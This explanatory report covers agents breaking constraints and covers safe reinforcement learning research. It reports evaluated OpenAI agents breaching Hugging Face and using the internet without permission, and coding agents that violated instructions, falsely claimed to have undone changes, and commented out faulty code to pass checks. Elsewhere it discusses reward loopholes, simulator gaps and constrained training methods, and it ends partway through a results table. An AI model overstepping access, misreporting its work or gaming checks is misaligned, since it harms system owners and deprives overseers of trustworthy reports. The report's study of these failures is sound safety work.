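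In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing reached computer systems outside the tests. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other companies' systems, and that some had used the internet without permission, which violated a limit on access rather than on a quantity.

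These agents were under evaluation and not in service, but they are relevant to deployed agents because they entered real systems that other people relied on.

The best available cost figure is for the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference they had spent 3 million GPU hours on it and had used AI agents to read more than 7 billion log entries. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one of the specialised processors that run AI models. Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this much computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of processor, and her own best guess was about $7 million.

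OpenAI reported the number of hours, while the dollar values are outside estimates that imply a price of $1.33 to $5 an hour. Forlini warns that OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. In that case, the incident mainly delayed research rather than adding to spending. The estimate leaves out staff time and any losses at the companies the agents entered. It dates from early August, when the full report on the incident was still pending.

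An owner's accounts can easily omit the cost of investigating a violation. In the invented cooling plant, each violation cost $5,000 plus its share of a possible outage, with nothing included for finding out what else the agent had done. But after discovering one violation, the owner may have to search every log for others. The cost of that search depends mainly on how much the agents did, and may be large even if the first violation caused little damage. Forlini reports that Anthropic investigated its own agents after the Hugging Face breach and found three similar cases.

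### 547 failures of coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas tried to build a broader record than the striking single cases that become news. They collected 16,586 public problem reports, called issues, from the code-hosting website GitHub. The issues concerned 13 models and coding tools, including Claude Code and Code Llama. Three language models narrowed them to 789 candidates, and three people read these and confirmed 547 as safety failures, all from ordinary use rather than deliberate attacks. They removed set-up errors, requests for new features, and bugs that had no effect on operations.

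The readers recorded the consequences of each incident, and an incident could have several:

| Consequence | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| System degradation | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1% |
| Security breach | 101 | 18.5% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8% |
| Loss of a feature | 18 | 3.3% |
| Legal or compliance risk | 11 | 2.0% |

System degradation includes crashes of live systems. In one data-loss case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The user wrote that the session had compromised 23 days of development.

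Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the 48 financial losses mainly to agents that rented more computing than a task needed. But their count of failure types includes only two incidents of that kind, and another 14 in which an agent used up computing resources. Even if all 16 led to financial loss, the other 32 losses would need a different explanation. They give a dollar figure for one example, the $2,400 database, so the study gives no basis for estimating a total or typical loss.

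The most common failure was violating an explicit instruction, which happened in 221 incidents (40.4%). In one, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. It then falsely claimed to have undone the change. It also added a component that did not work on the developer's platform, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency return to the earlier version. These incidents violated written limits, so the study doesn't measure how often agents exceeded a numerical cost budget.

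It also doesn't establish how many of the failures came from reinforcement learning. The closest category is "reward exploitation", which Al Hasan and Biswas found in 122 incidents. In these, an agent satisfied a visible check without doing the task, for example by turning faulty code into comments so that the errors disappeared. Training that rewards a model for passing automatic checks could plausibly encourage this, but the readers inferred the cause from users' descriptions and had no access to the models' training. After a closer look at 15 incidents, Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, a split they treat as preliminary.

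The readers agreed closely with one another. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 on a test set of 30 issues and 1.00 on another of 39, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They had first labelled 100 issues together, so the scores show that they applied the same definitions consistently, but not whether the users' reports were accurate.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents, nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity. That share probably overstates how severe failures usually are, because a user who has lost three weeks of work is more likely to file a report than one who has found a clumsy line of code. Dividing 547 by 16,586 doesn't give a failure rate, because 16,586 is the number of complaints, not tasks, and nobody in the study counted how often agents worked without trouble.

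The lack of usage figures also limits the comparison between tasks. Bug fixing and system set-up accounted for more than 65% of the incidents, and about two-thirds of the failures in each were of high or critical severity. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk grows with an agent's freedom to change things. This is convincing, because an agent that can only read files cannot delete them. But these may also be the tasks that people most often give to coding agents, and Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their figures measure where reports concentrate, not how risky each task is. Monthly failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 182 in August and fell to 99 in October, but without usage figures nobody can tell whether the agents changed or the number in use did.

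### Why industrial losses are hard to find

These records come largely from software, where users can report failures publicly within minutes. Owners of cooling plants and factories have no comparable place to report failures and little reason to want one. Few losses from reinforcement learning controllers have been made public, which could mean that few such controllers are in service, that their safeguards work, or that owners keep the losses private.

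Few losses have been recorded, probably in part because few reinforcement learning controllers have been deployed. Much of the work on them is still research, and a controller on a test rig can damage little beyond the rig.

Safeguards may also have prevented losses. Many industrial plants had alarms, automatic cut-outs and conventional controllers long before anyone added a learned policy. If these work, a bad action leads only to a blocked command or a brief return to manual control, without a recorded loss. The absence of reported losses doesn't prove that this is happening. That would require logs of how often a safety filter or fallback controller overrode the policy, and what action the policy had selected each time.

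It is at least as plausible that losses occurred but were not made public. The details of Knight's failure are public because a regulator published its investigation, and PocketOS's loss is known because the founder wrote about it. The financial-services provider with the $50,000 bill remains anonymous. A manufacturer that loses a batch of product to a bad control policy may tell only its insurer and supplier. A public accident report may identify the pump that failed without recording whether the controller used a learned policy or fixed rules.

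A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no losses occurred, as a calculation with the invented cooling agent shows. Suppose 50 plants run it for a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an outage on any day. They would have 1.8 outages on average, with an 84% chance of at least one. If owners make only one outage in ten public, the chance that any outage becomes public is 17%. The public record for that year would most likely show no outages, although the expected damage at $4 million an outage is about $7.3 million.

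Few deployments and undisclosed losses probably explain more of the gap than good safeguards do, but this is a judgement. Testing it would require owners to publish how many hours their learned controllers had run, how often those controllers broke a limit, and how often something else stopped them. Without those figures, neither a list of dramatic failures nor a lack of reports shows how often deployed agents cause losses.

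## How much do agents violate constraints while they learn?

Unlike the owners of real plants, researchers who train agents in simulators can count and publish every violation. In their results, an agent can exceed its limit on violations for about a quarter of training and still finish within it.

### Why learning produces violations

An agent that learns by trial and error often has to try an action before it can know the action's cost. A cooling agent that has never slowed the fans on a hot afternoon has no data on how hot the servers will get if it does. The training algorithm also usually has to run a policy for a batch of episodes to find out that the policy's average cost is above the budget, and by then the violations have happened.

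The usual correction comes late as well. Lagrangian methods, which penalise cost through the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, adjust it after each batch:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+$$

Here $J_C(\pi_k)$ is the average cost in batch $k$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) start $\lambda$ at 0.001, set $\eta$ to 0.035 and use a budget of 25. Each batch, which they call an epoch, has 20,000 steps (20 episodes of 1,000).

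The following run uses their settings but an invented agent. Pursuing reward raises the agent's average cost by 3 per epoch, and each unit of $\lambda$ lowers it by 5, so the two effects cancel when $\lambda$ is 0.6.

| Epoch | Average cost | Compared with budget of 25 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 5.0 over | 0.001 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 8.0 over | 0.18 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 10.1 over | 0.46 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 10.8 over | 0.81 |
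| 4 | 34.8 | 9.8 over | 1.19 |
| 5 | 31.8 | 6.8 over | 1.53 |
| 6 | 27.2 | 2.2 over | 1.77 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 3.7 under | 1.85 |

The cost keeps rising until epoch 3 because the multiplier is still too small to stop it. The agent spends seven epochs, or 140 episodes, over budget. By epoch 7 the multiplier is three times as large as necessary, so the agent becomes far too cautious, and its cost falls to about 4.5 in epoch 11. The multiplier then drops to zero and is still there when the cost goes back over budget in epoch 19, so the agent receives no penalty.

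Tuning helps only partly. Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting multiplier for PPO-Lag, the PPO algorithm with this update added. High values often made the agent too cautious, and low values could lead to long violations or swings in cost.

Errors in the cost critic can cause further violations. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the critic tends to underestimate cost because the agent looks for actions with low estimates. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 30, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 25 or 35 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 25 three times out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 27.5 rather than 30. With ten such actions, it averages almost exactly 25. The critic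 also learns the value of each state from its estimates for the next one, so the error spreads to earlier states.

This argument applies to methods that always pick the action with the lowest estimated cost. Many constrained algorithms instead shift action probabilities gradually, and for these the proof by Gao and colleagues assumes that the critic already underestimates cost. Their measurements are more persuasive. For two standard algorithms on several tasks, they compared the critic's estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes and found that the critic consistently underestimated cost during training. An agent with such a critic will treat some high-reward actions as safe even though they break the limit.

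### Constrained policy optimisation

Joshua Achiam and colleagues published *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) in 2017, and later work still uses it as a reference point. CPO is designed to keep each update within the budget instead of raising a penalty afterwards. It searches only the policies close to the current one, called the *trust region*, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. The region's size $\varphi$ limits how much the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old ones, averaged over the states that the old policy visits. This limit is needed because the data come from the old policy and contain little information about situations that only a very different policy would reach.

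CPO comes with a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget. From a result in the 2017 paper that Gao and colleagues quote, the new policy's expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $\epsilon$ is the largest change in future cost, across all states, when the agent takes one action from the new policy and then follows the old one.

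The bound is weak at ordinary settings. Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varphi = 0.01$, which makes the last term about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, and with a budget of 25 the bound is above that maximum once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.054. Guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 2.5 when $\epsilon$ is 0.05 would require a trust region nearly 800 times smaller, which makes each step about 28 times shorter. The bound also depends on accurate cost estimates, and Gao and colleagues found that CPO's critic was among those that underestimated costs.

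In practice, CPO exceeds its cost limit by far less than this worst case allows. In four of the tasks that Belouadah and colleagues used, its average cost over the last 100 epochs was between 26.9 and 33.3, against a limit of 25.

If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues give a small example, with a budget of zero, in which recovery permanently limits the reward the agent can earn. The best policy passes through a state where one action is unsafe and another is safe and earns the reward. CPO can lower its cost by avoiding that state or by learning the safe action there. Its recovery steps never make the agent more likely to enter the state, so an agent that initially enters it half the time can never earn more than half the available reward.

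### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues tried to correct the critic directly. Their method, MICE, stores the unsafe states the agent met under its previous policy. During training, it adds an artificial cost to any new state that resembles the ten closest stored ones. This added cost grows when the critic's estimates are too low and shrinks when they are too high.

The tests of MICE covered four navigation tasks and four running or walking tasks, with 10 million training steps and a cost budget of 25. The comparison included a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier and two methods, Saute and Simmer, that aim for zero violations. In the running and walking tasks, MICE's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. It matched Saute and a variant of Simmer on safety and earned more reward. In the navigation tasks, it reduced violations while earning similar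 or higher reward than the other methods.

Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the artificial cost with a constant. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Making the critic more pessimistic everywhere therefore doesn't fix the problem, which suggests that the memory itself matters.

"Zero violations" here means that the average cost stayed at or below 25. The agents still had to enter unsafe states, because the memory starts empty and fills only with unsafe states that the agent has visited. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing data in areas such as driving, where collecting new examples of danger would be too expensive.

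### Recovering faster after a violation

CSPO, the method that Belouadah and colleagues propose, leaves the multiplier in place and adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget. The policy update then uses an effective multiplier of

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{[J_C-d]_+}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the current excess cost, and the denominator measures how sharply the cost changes when the policy's parameters change. The more sharply it changes, the smaller the correction, to avoid overshooting. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how strong the correction is.

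One study compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, training for 500 epochs with a cost budget of 25. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lag. "Violations" apparently means the number of epochs with an average cost above the budget, and recovery time is the average number of epochs before the cost fell back within it.

| Task | Violations: CSPO | Violations: PPO-Lag | Recovery: CSPO | Recovery: PPO-Lag |
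|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 66 | 112 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| PointButton | 104 | 83 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| CarGoal | 117 | 141 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| CarButton | 116 | 214 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 123 | 122 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 101 | 140 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 40 | 110 | 8.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 13 | 83 | 2.3 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 28 | 4.4 | 8.7 |

The first four are navigation tasks, and the others involve moving under a speed limit. CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag in all nine tasks but did not always have fewer violations. In Humanoid, for example, CSPO had 101 violations, while another method, CUP, had 36. This is consistent with how CSPO works, since it starts correcting only after the policy has gone over budget.

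By the end of training, CSPO's average cost was within the budget on every task. In Ant it was 24.5 against a budget of 25, but the agent had been over budget in about a quarter of all epochs. Lagrangian training tends to push a policy towards the limit when behaviour that raises cost also raises reward, and a policy that averages just below the limit will often exceed it by chance. An owner who cannot accept that could train the agent with a lower budget than the real one and give up some reward.

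### Learning from stored experience

Off-policy methods reuse stored experience from earlier policies, so they usually need fewer new steps on the system, which is useful when each step can cause damage. But Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, argue that these methods are especially prone to moving back and forth across the constraint limit. Once the policy is within the limit, the multiplier falls and training for reward pushes the policy back over it. The critics may also be unreliable inside the safe region, because most of their data come from outside it or near its edge.

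When the cost critic predicts that the policy's action will exceed the budget, the method samples small random changes to that action, 15 in the movement tasks and 63 in navigation, to find a nearby action with a lower predicted violation. Training then pulls the policy towards that action. A second multiplier controls the strength of the pull. It does not fall when the policy becomes safe again, so the pull resumes at full strength if the policy later becomes unsafe. The method changes only training, and the agent still executes whatever action its policy picks.

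Two versions of SGPC were tested on eight tasks against five other off-policy methods. After training, each method ran for 500 episodes per task. With a budget of 25, both versions averaged below 16 on every task. The contrast was greatest for a simulated hopping robot, where TD3-Lag, a standard Lagrangian method, averaged 73 against a budget of 25, 7 against 15 and 390 against 5. The same algorithm with SGPC stayed below 1 at all three budgets, but at the budget of 25 it earned less reward than TD3-Lag, about 827 compared with 1,096.

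These figures describe finished policies, but the learning curves also show smaller swings in cost during training. Individual episodes can still exceed the cost limit. In one navigation task, the safer version's cost averaged 9.6 with a standard deviation of 12.6, so some episodes probably exceeded 25.

SGPC also depends on the kind of critic that Gao and colleagues found too optimistic. If the critic predicts that an unsafe action is within budget, SGPC does nothing. Liu and colleagues subtract the critic's average error, estimated from recent episodes, but applying the same correction in every state cannot remove an error that occurs only in dangerous states.

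### How many episodes are enough

Theory can say how much experience an agent needs before its policy meets the constraint. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study systems with a finite number of states $S$ and actions $A$, and episodes of $H$ steps. Reward and cost are each at most 1 per step. The result has two cases, depending on whether the final policy may exceed the budget slightly:

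$$K_{\text{small violation allowed}}\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad K_{\text{no violation allowed}}\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

$K$ is the number of learning episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The final policy's expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. In the first case, its expected cost may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. In the second case, $\zeta$ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. If the budget is 20 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 15, then $\zeta$ is 5.

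This margin matters because the estimated cost still has an error of roughly $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$ per episode after $K$ episodes. When a small violation is acceptable, the error only has to fall below $\varepsilon$, which gives the first formula.

When no violation is acceptable, the algorithm trains to a budget reduced by a buffer $\Delta$, and its error must not exceed $\Delta$. A larger buffer allows more error but sacrifices reward. Using the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes can lower the cost by $\Delta$, but each of those episodes can forfeit up to $H$ in reward. To keep the loss within $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm sets $\Delta = \zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$. A smaller margin $\zeta$ therefore makes the buffer smaller, which requires more accurate estimates and more episodes.

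For episodes of 50 steps with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a margin of $\zeta = 5$, the buffer is 0.05, and ruling out violations takes about $H^2/\zeta^2 = 100$ times as many episodes as allowing small ones. If the margin is 2.5, it takes about 400 times as many. If the budget is zero, there is no margin and the second formula doesn't apply.

No algorithm can improve much on either result in the worst case, because the first count matches the known minimum for learning without a constraint and the second matches a known minimum for learning with one. So in this setting, the constraint does not make learning much harder unless the final policy has to meet it exactly.

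However, neither formula guarantees safety during the learning episodes. The algorithm assigns low estimated costs to actions it has seldom tried so that it will explore them. When Liu and colleagues total the violations, they also let cautious episodes cancel out violations in others. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies used during learning. Its expected cost is within the budget, but some of those policies may exceed it.

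### Starting from a safe policy

To avoid violations while learning, the agent needs some prior knowledge of what is dangerous. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, supply this knowledge as a cautious policy that already meets the constraint. It might come from logged data or a simulator. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act on the real system as long as the cautious one could still take over without exceeding the budget. Before each step it checks whether

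$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\gamma^{i}c(s_i,a_i)}_{\text{cost so far}}+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

$Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. SOOPER adds more to the estimate when the agent's model is less certain about a situation. If the sum reaches the budget, the agent follows the cautious policy instead.

For example, a cooling agent might have a budget of 25 minutes above its temperature limit, with no discounting. It has used 10 minutes when it proposes to slow the fans. Slowing them and then following the cautious policy is estimated to add 8 minutes, for a total of 18, so the new policy may act. Later, when the agent has used 19 minutes, a similar proposal is estimated to add 7. The total would be 26, which is over budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

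The new policy does its riskier exploration inside a learned model of the plant. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives only a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can safely earn more. As real data accumulate, the model becomes more certain, the cost estimates fall, and the new policy gets more room to act.

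Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure meets the constraint in every learning episode. They also tested it on simulated benchmarks and on physical hardware. The proof requires several assumptions:

- Random disturbances follow a bell curve, though the proof could also cover some similar distributions.
- The plant, the reward and the cost respond smoothly to changes, and the engineer knows numerical limits on how abruptly they can do so.
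- The true behaviour of the plant always lies within the model's stated range of uncertainty.
- From every state, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint.

The last assumption may be the hardest to check. A data centre's existing controller may have run for many years without a violation, but only in the situations it normally creates. A learning agent can bring the data centre into states the old controller has never handled. The guarantee also applies only to expected cost, so rare, severe episodes remain possible.

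A safety filter needs less preparation. In 2018 Gal Dalal and colleagues described one that learns from logged data how each action changes a measured quantity, such as temperature. It replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it predicts to be safe. For example, suppose a server room is at 26°C, the limit is 27°C, and every 10% cut in fan speed adds 0.5°C over the next minute. If the agent proposes a 30% cut, the filter reduces it to 20%.

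Wagner and colleagues observe that methods of this kind typically need accurate models and can take a lot of computing. A filter that looks only one step ahead also can't help once every available action leads to a violation.

### Training in simulation or on the real system

Wagner and colleagues do not address safety during learning. They assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting that safely contains any violations, and they evaluate only the deployed policy. Under this assumption, the violation counts for CSPO and PPO-Lag measure wasted computing time and unstable training, but not harm.

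Others reject the assumption for many uses. In their work on episode counts, Liu and colleagues argue that robots and cars often have to collect data by acting in the real world, where a violation during training can injure people or damage equipment. Wendl and colleagues want agents to be able to keep adapting outside the simulator, including after conditions change, so they require every learning episode to be safe.

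The disagreement is fairly narrow, because Wagner and colleagues do not claim that every system has a good simulator, and SOOPER can use a simulator to produce its cautious policy. An owner could train in simulation first, then allow only limited, supervised learning on the real plant. Which stage matters more depends on how well the simulator matches the plant. The match was close enough for the humanoid robot of Mestres and colleagues, but it may not be for a data-centre cooling plant.

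Owners who have a good simulator have strong reason to train the agent there, because even the better methods for limiting violations still allow many. The agent in the worked example needed 140 episodes to get back within its budget. That might take minutes in a simulator, but it would take more than four and a half months on a cooling plant where each episode lasts a day. An owner without a simulator would therefore need a safe starting policy or a reliable filter before learning begins, and would have to test the assumptions behind it on that plant.

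## Why do agents that passed in training violate constraints in service?

An agent passes in training when its measured cost stays within budget in the simulator or logged data it learned from. It can still violate the constraint in service because the real system may respond differently from the simulator, the cost function may omit or underweight a hazard, the policy may have met its budget only on average, or conditions may change after training.

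The owner of a cooling plant can use its records to help tell these causes apart. If the simulator was wrong, violations tend to begin in the first days of service. If the plant has changed, they begin later, perhaps just after a repair. If the cost function omitted a hazard, equipment fails while the logged cost stays low. If the budget held only on average, violations occur at about the same rate as in training.

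### Errors in the simulator

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator reproduces contact and motion only approximately. Small errors may not matter to a cautious controller, but training often pushes a policy close to the limit. Suppose a simulator predicts the temperature of a server room to within half a degree, and the limit is 27°C. A controller that holds the room at 25°C stays within the limit despite the error. But suppose an agent finds that it saves the most electricity at a predicted 26.9°C. If the real room is 0.3°C warmer than predicted, the agent breaks the limit every time it uses that setting.

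The search for reward can also favour actions whose outcomes a learned model of the system predicts too optimistically, much as it favours actions whose costs a critic underestimates. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. Its model predicts a clear path, the robot takes it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

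A simulator may also represent a different plant from the one the agent will control. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a training simulator whose settings come from a typical industrial cooling facility. An agent trained in that simulator must still control a particular building with its own pumps, pipes and sensors.

Learning from logs avoids the simulator but can produce a similar mismatch. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained on less than a year of records from a conventional controller that followed fixed rules and often repeated the same settings. The models often learned to predict from the state of the plant alone, and their predictions fitted the logs well because the settings hardly varied. But the agent chooses actions by their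 predicted effects, so a model that predicts the same result for every action is no use for choosing between them.

Average prediction error could not reveal this fault, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One test checked how predicted energy use changed when a plant's chiller setting moved half a degree up or down from 42°F.

### Hazards that the cost function misses

Luo and colleagues found that building managers can easily say whether a given situation breaks a constraint but struggle to list every constraint in advance. After many discussions with the managers and Trane, which supplied the conventional controllers, the team arrived at 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. One of these compared a temperature with a formula containing six other quantities, some of which the managers could change. If nobody mentions a hazard in such discussions, no constraint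 keeps the agent away from it.

The list could also be too strict. Some combinations of action limits left the agent with no permitted action, and some sensor limits were so tight that both the agent and the conventional controller broke them. When this happened, the team revised the limits with Trane. Recorded violations may therefore fall because a limit was loosened, without the policy becoming any safer.

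A hazard may also develop over a longer period than the agent considers. Chillers in a plant have to share running time over several weeks, but the effect of a change in water flow appears within about five minutes. The team did not let the agent control the order in which the chillers ran, because that would have required predicting weeks ahead.

A designer can anticipate a hazard and still penalize it too little. In the cooling simulator described above, a hard violation ends the episode, which is meant to deter the agent. But if the reward at each step is minus the electricity used, an agent that ends the episode early also avoids the negative rewards for all later electricity use. It could then gain by breaking the limit at once, unless the designer adds a penalty larger than the total it avoids.

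### Policies that fall short of a zero budget

An agent that violates a constraint in service may be behaving exactly as it did in training, where it met its budget only on average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) identifies this as a problem for chemical plants and similar processes, which typically need limits to hold at every step, both in learning and in service. Standard constrained methods mainly aim for a finished policy that meets the limits on average.

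Setting the budget to zero should solve this, because it allows no violations. Wagner and colleagues gave ten existing methods a zero budget and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO, on seven simulated tasks. They trained every method in five runs of 20 million steps each. Each SB-TRPO update aims for at least 75% of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward.

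The table gives the share of episodes without any violation at the end of training, with the average reward in brackets.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% (7.5) | 99% (0.96) | 86% (8.7) |
| Point Push | 79% (0.43) | 77% (−1.6) | 59% (−0.47) |
| Car Push | 71% (0.53) | 93% (−1.4) | 65% (−0.2) |
| Point Goal | 68% (2.4) | 86% (−1.5) | 47% (2.8) |
| Car Goal | 66% (2.1) | 82% (−0.89) | 45% (2.6) |
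| Hopper | 100% (860) | 100% (880) | 58% (890) |
| Swimmer | 98% (49) | 99% (−3.8) | 57% (40) |

On the four Push and Goal tasks, no method came close to eliminating violations. CPO was safer than SB-TRPO on three of them, but its reward was negative on all four, so it was safer largely because it failed at the tasks.

In Car Goal, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, but the average cost across all episodes was only 18. The policy would therefore have passed a test with the usual cost budget of 25, even though its unsafe episodes had an average cost above 50.

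These results come from the same simulator the agents trained in, so neither a simulator error nor a change in conditions can explain them. Wagner and colleagues suspect that cost signals are too rare and estimates from limited samples too noisy. They prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO reaches zero cost in a system with finitely many states, if a zero-cost policy exists, but the practical version relies on approximations. They recommend additional safeguards in deployment.

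They also gave the existing methods a budget of 15. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly, but the agents became clearly less safe. An owner who sets a loose budget as a precaution should therefore expect the agent to use it.

### Changes after training

Cooling equipment changes while it runs. Luo and colleagues describe mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion that reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and temperature sensors that drift out of calibration. Cleaning a heat exchanger or recalibrating a sensor then suddenly changes the chiller's capacity or the sensor's readings. Engineers also changed the software that passed the agent's commands to the equipment several times during the trial. So even good maintenance can put a policy in a situation it didn't encounter in training.

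Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, separates two ways in which change causes violations. The constraint itself may be out of date, as when a following distance that was safe in light traffic is too short in dense traffic. Or the new constraint may be right, but the agent may adapt too slowly to meet it. His method, LILAC+, forecasts conditions $H$ steps ahead and calculates

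$$\rho=\frac{(\text{forecast change in conditions})/H}{\text{fastest change the agent can safely follow}}$$

If conditions will change by 6 units over three steps and the agent can adapt to 1 unit of change per step, $\rho$ is 2. The method tightens its constraints before the change arrives whenever $\rho$ is above 1.

In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ had fewer violations than agents with fixed constraints or none, and its reward remained competitive. But it got its information about current traffic conditions partly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors. It also estimated the agent's ability to adapt from recent changes the agent had handled, so the estimate may be unreliable for a much larger change.

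### Learning new conditions and forgetting old ones

A policy that continues to learn in service can adapt to change, but it may lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study at Vanderbilt University, tested whether agents could both avoid this forgetting and stay safe.

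Their first benchmark is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with a speed limit of 3.2096 metres per second. Each step above the limit has a cost of 1. After every million steps, the robot loses its front or back leg or gets it back, in a fixed sequence that returns to each condition at least once. The second, Ant, is a four-legged robot with a limit of 2.6222 metres per second. It loses both front legs or both back legs. In the third, a robot arm must turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

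The study compared eight methods. PPO has no protection against violations or forgetting. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method with a more responsive multiplier, aim to limit cost. Experience replay mixes old experience into new updates to preserve earlier skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which the study added to PPO, penalises changes to the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks:

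$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\omega}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Training minimises $L$, whose first term measures performance on the current task. $\theta_i$ is one of the network's weights, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of an earlier task. $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier behaviour depended on that weight, and $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty.

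The other two methods, both from the Vanderbilt team, adapt EWC to account for safety. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC doesn't change the reward, but gives less protection to weights associated with behaviour that incurs cost, so that the agent can unlearn it.

The next table gives average results from five runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward when the agent returns to a task, as a fraction of the reward range for that task. Cost is the total incurred per visit to a task during training, so it can rank the methods but not show whether they met a budget.

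| Method | HalfCheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
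| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

CPO kept violations low but forgot the most on both robots. EWC alone did little for safety, and CF-EWC was hardly better, so letting an agent forget unsafe behaviour did not stop it from breaking the limit again. Safe EWC violated the limit least on both robots and forgot much less than CPO. Experience replay kept violations low on HalfCheetah mainly because the robot barely learned to run, and the method ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

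Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to preserve both safety and earlier skills. Their results on the running robots support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. On HalfCheetah, CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO and incurred about one-thirteenth of the constraint cost. On Ant, both Lagrangian methods forgot almost nothing, but most methods were still learning to control Ant late in the sequence, so they had little skill to lose.

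The robot arm is harder:

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
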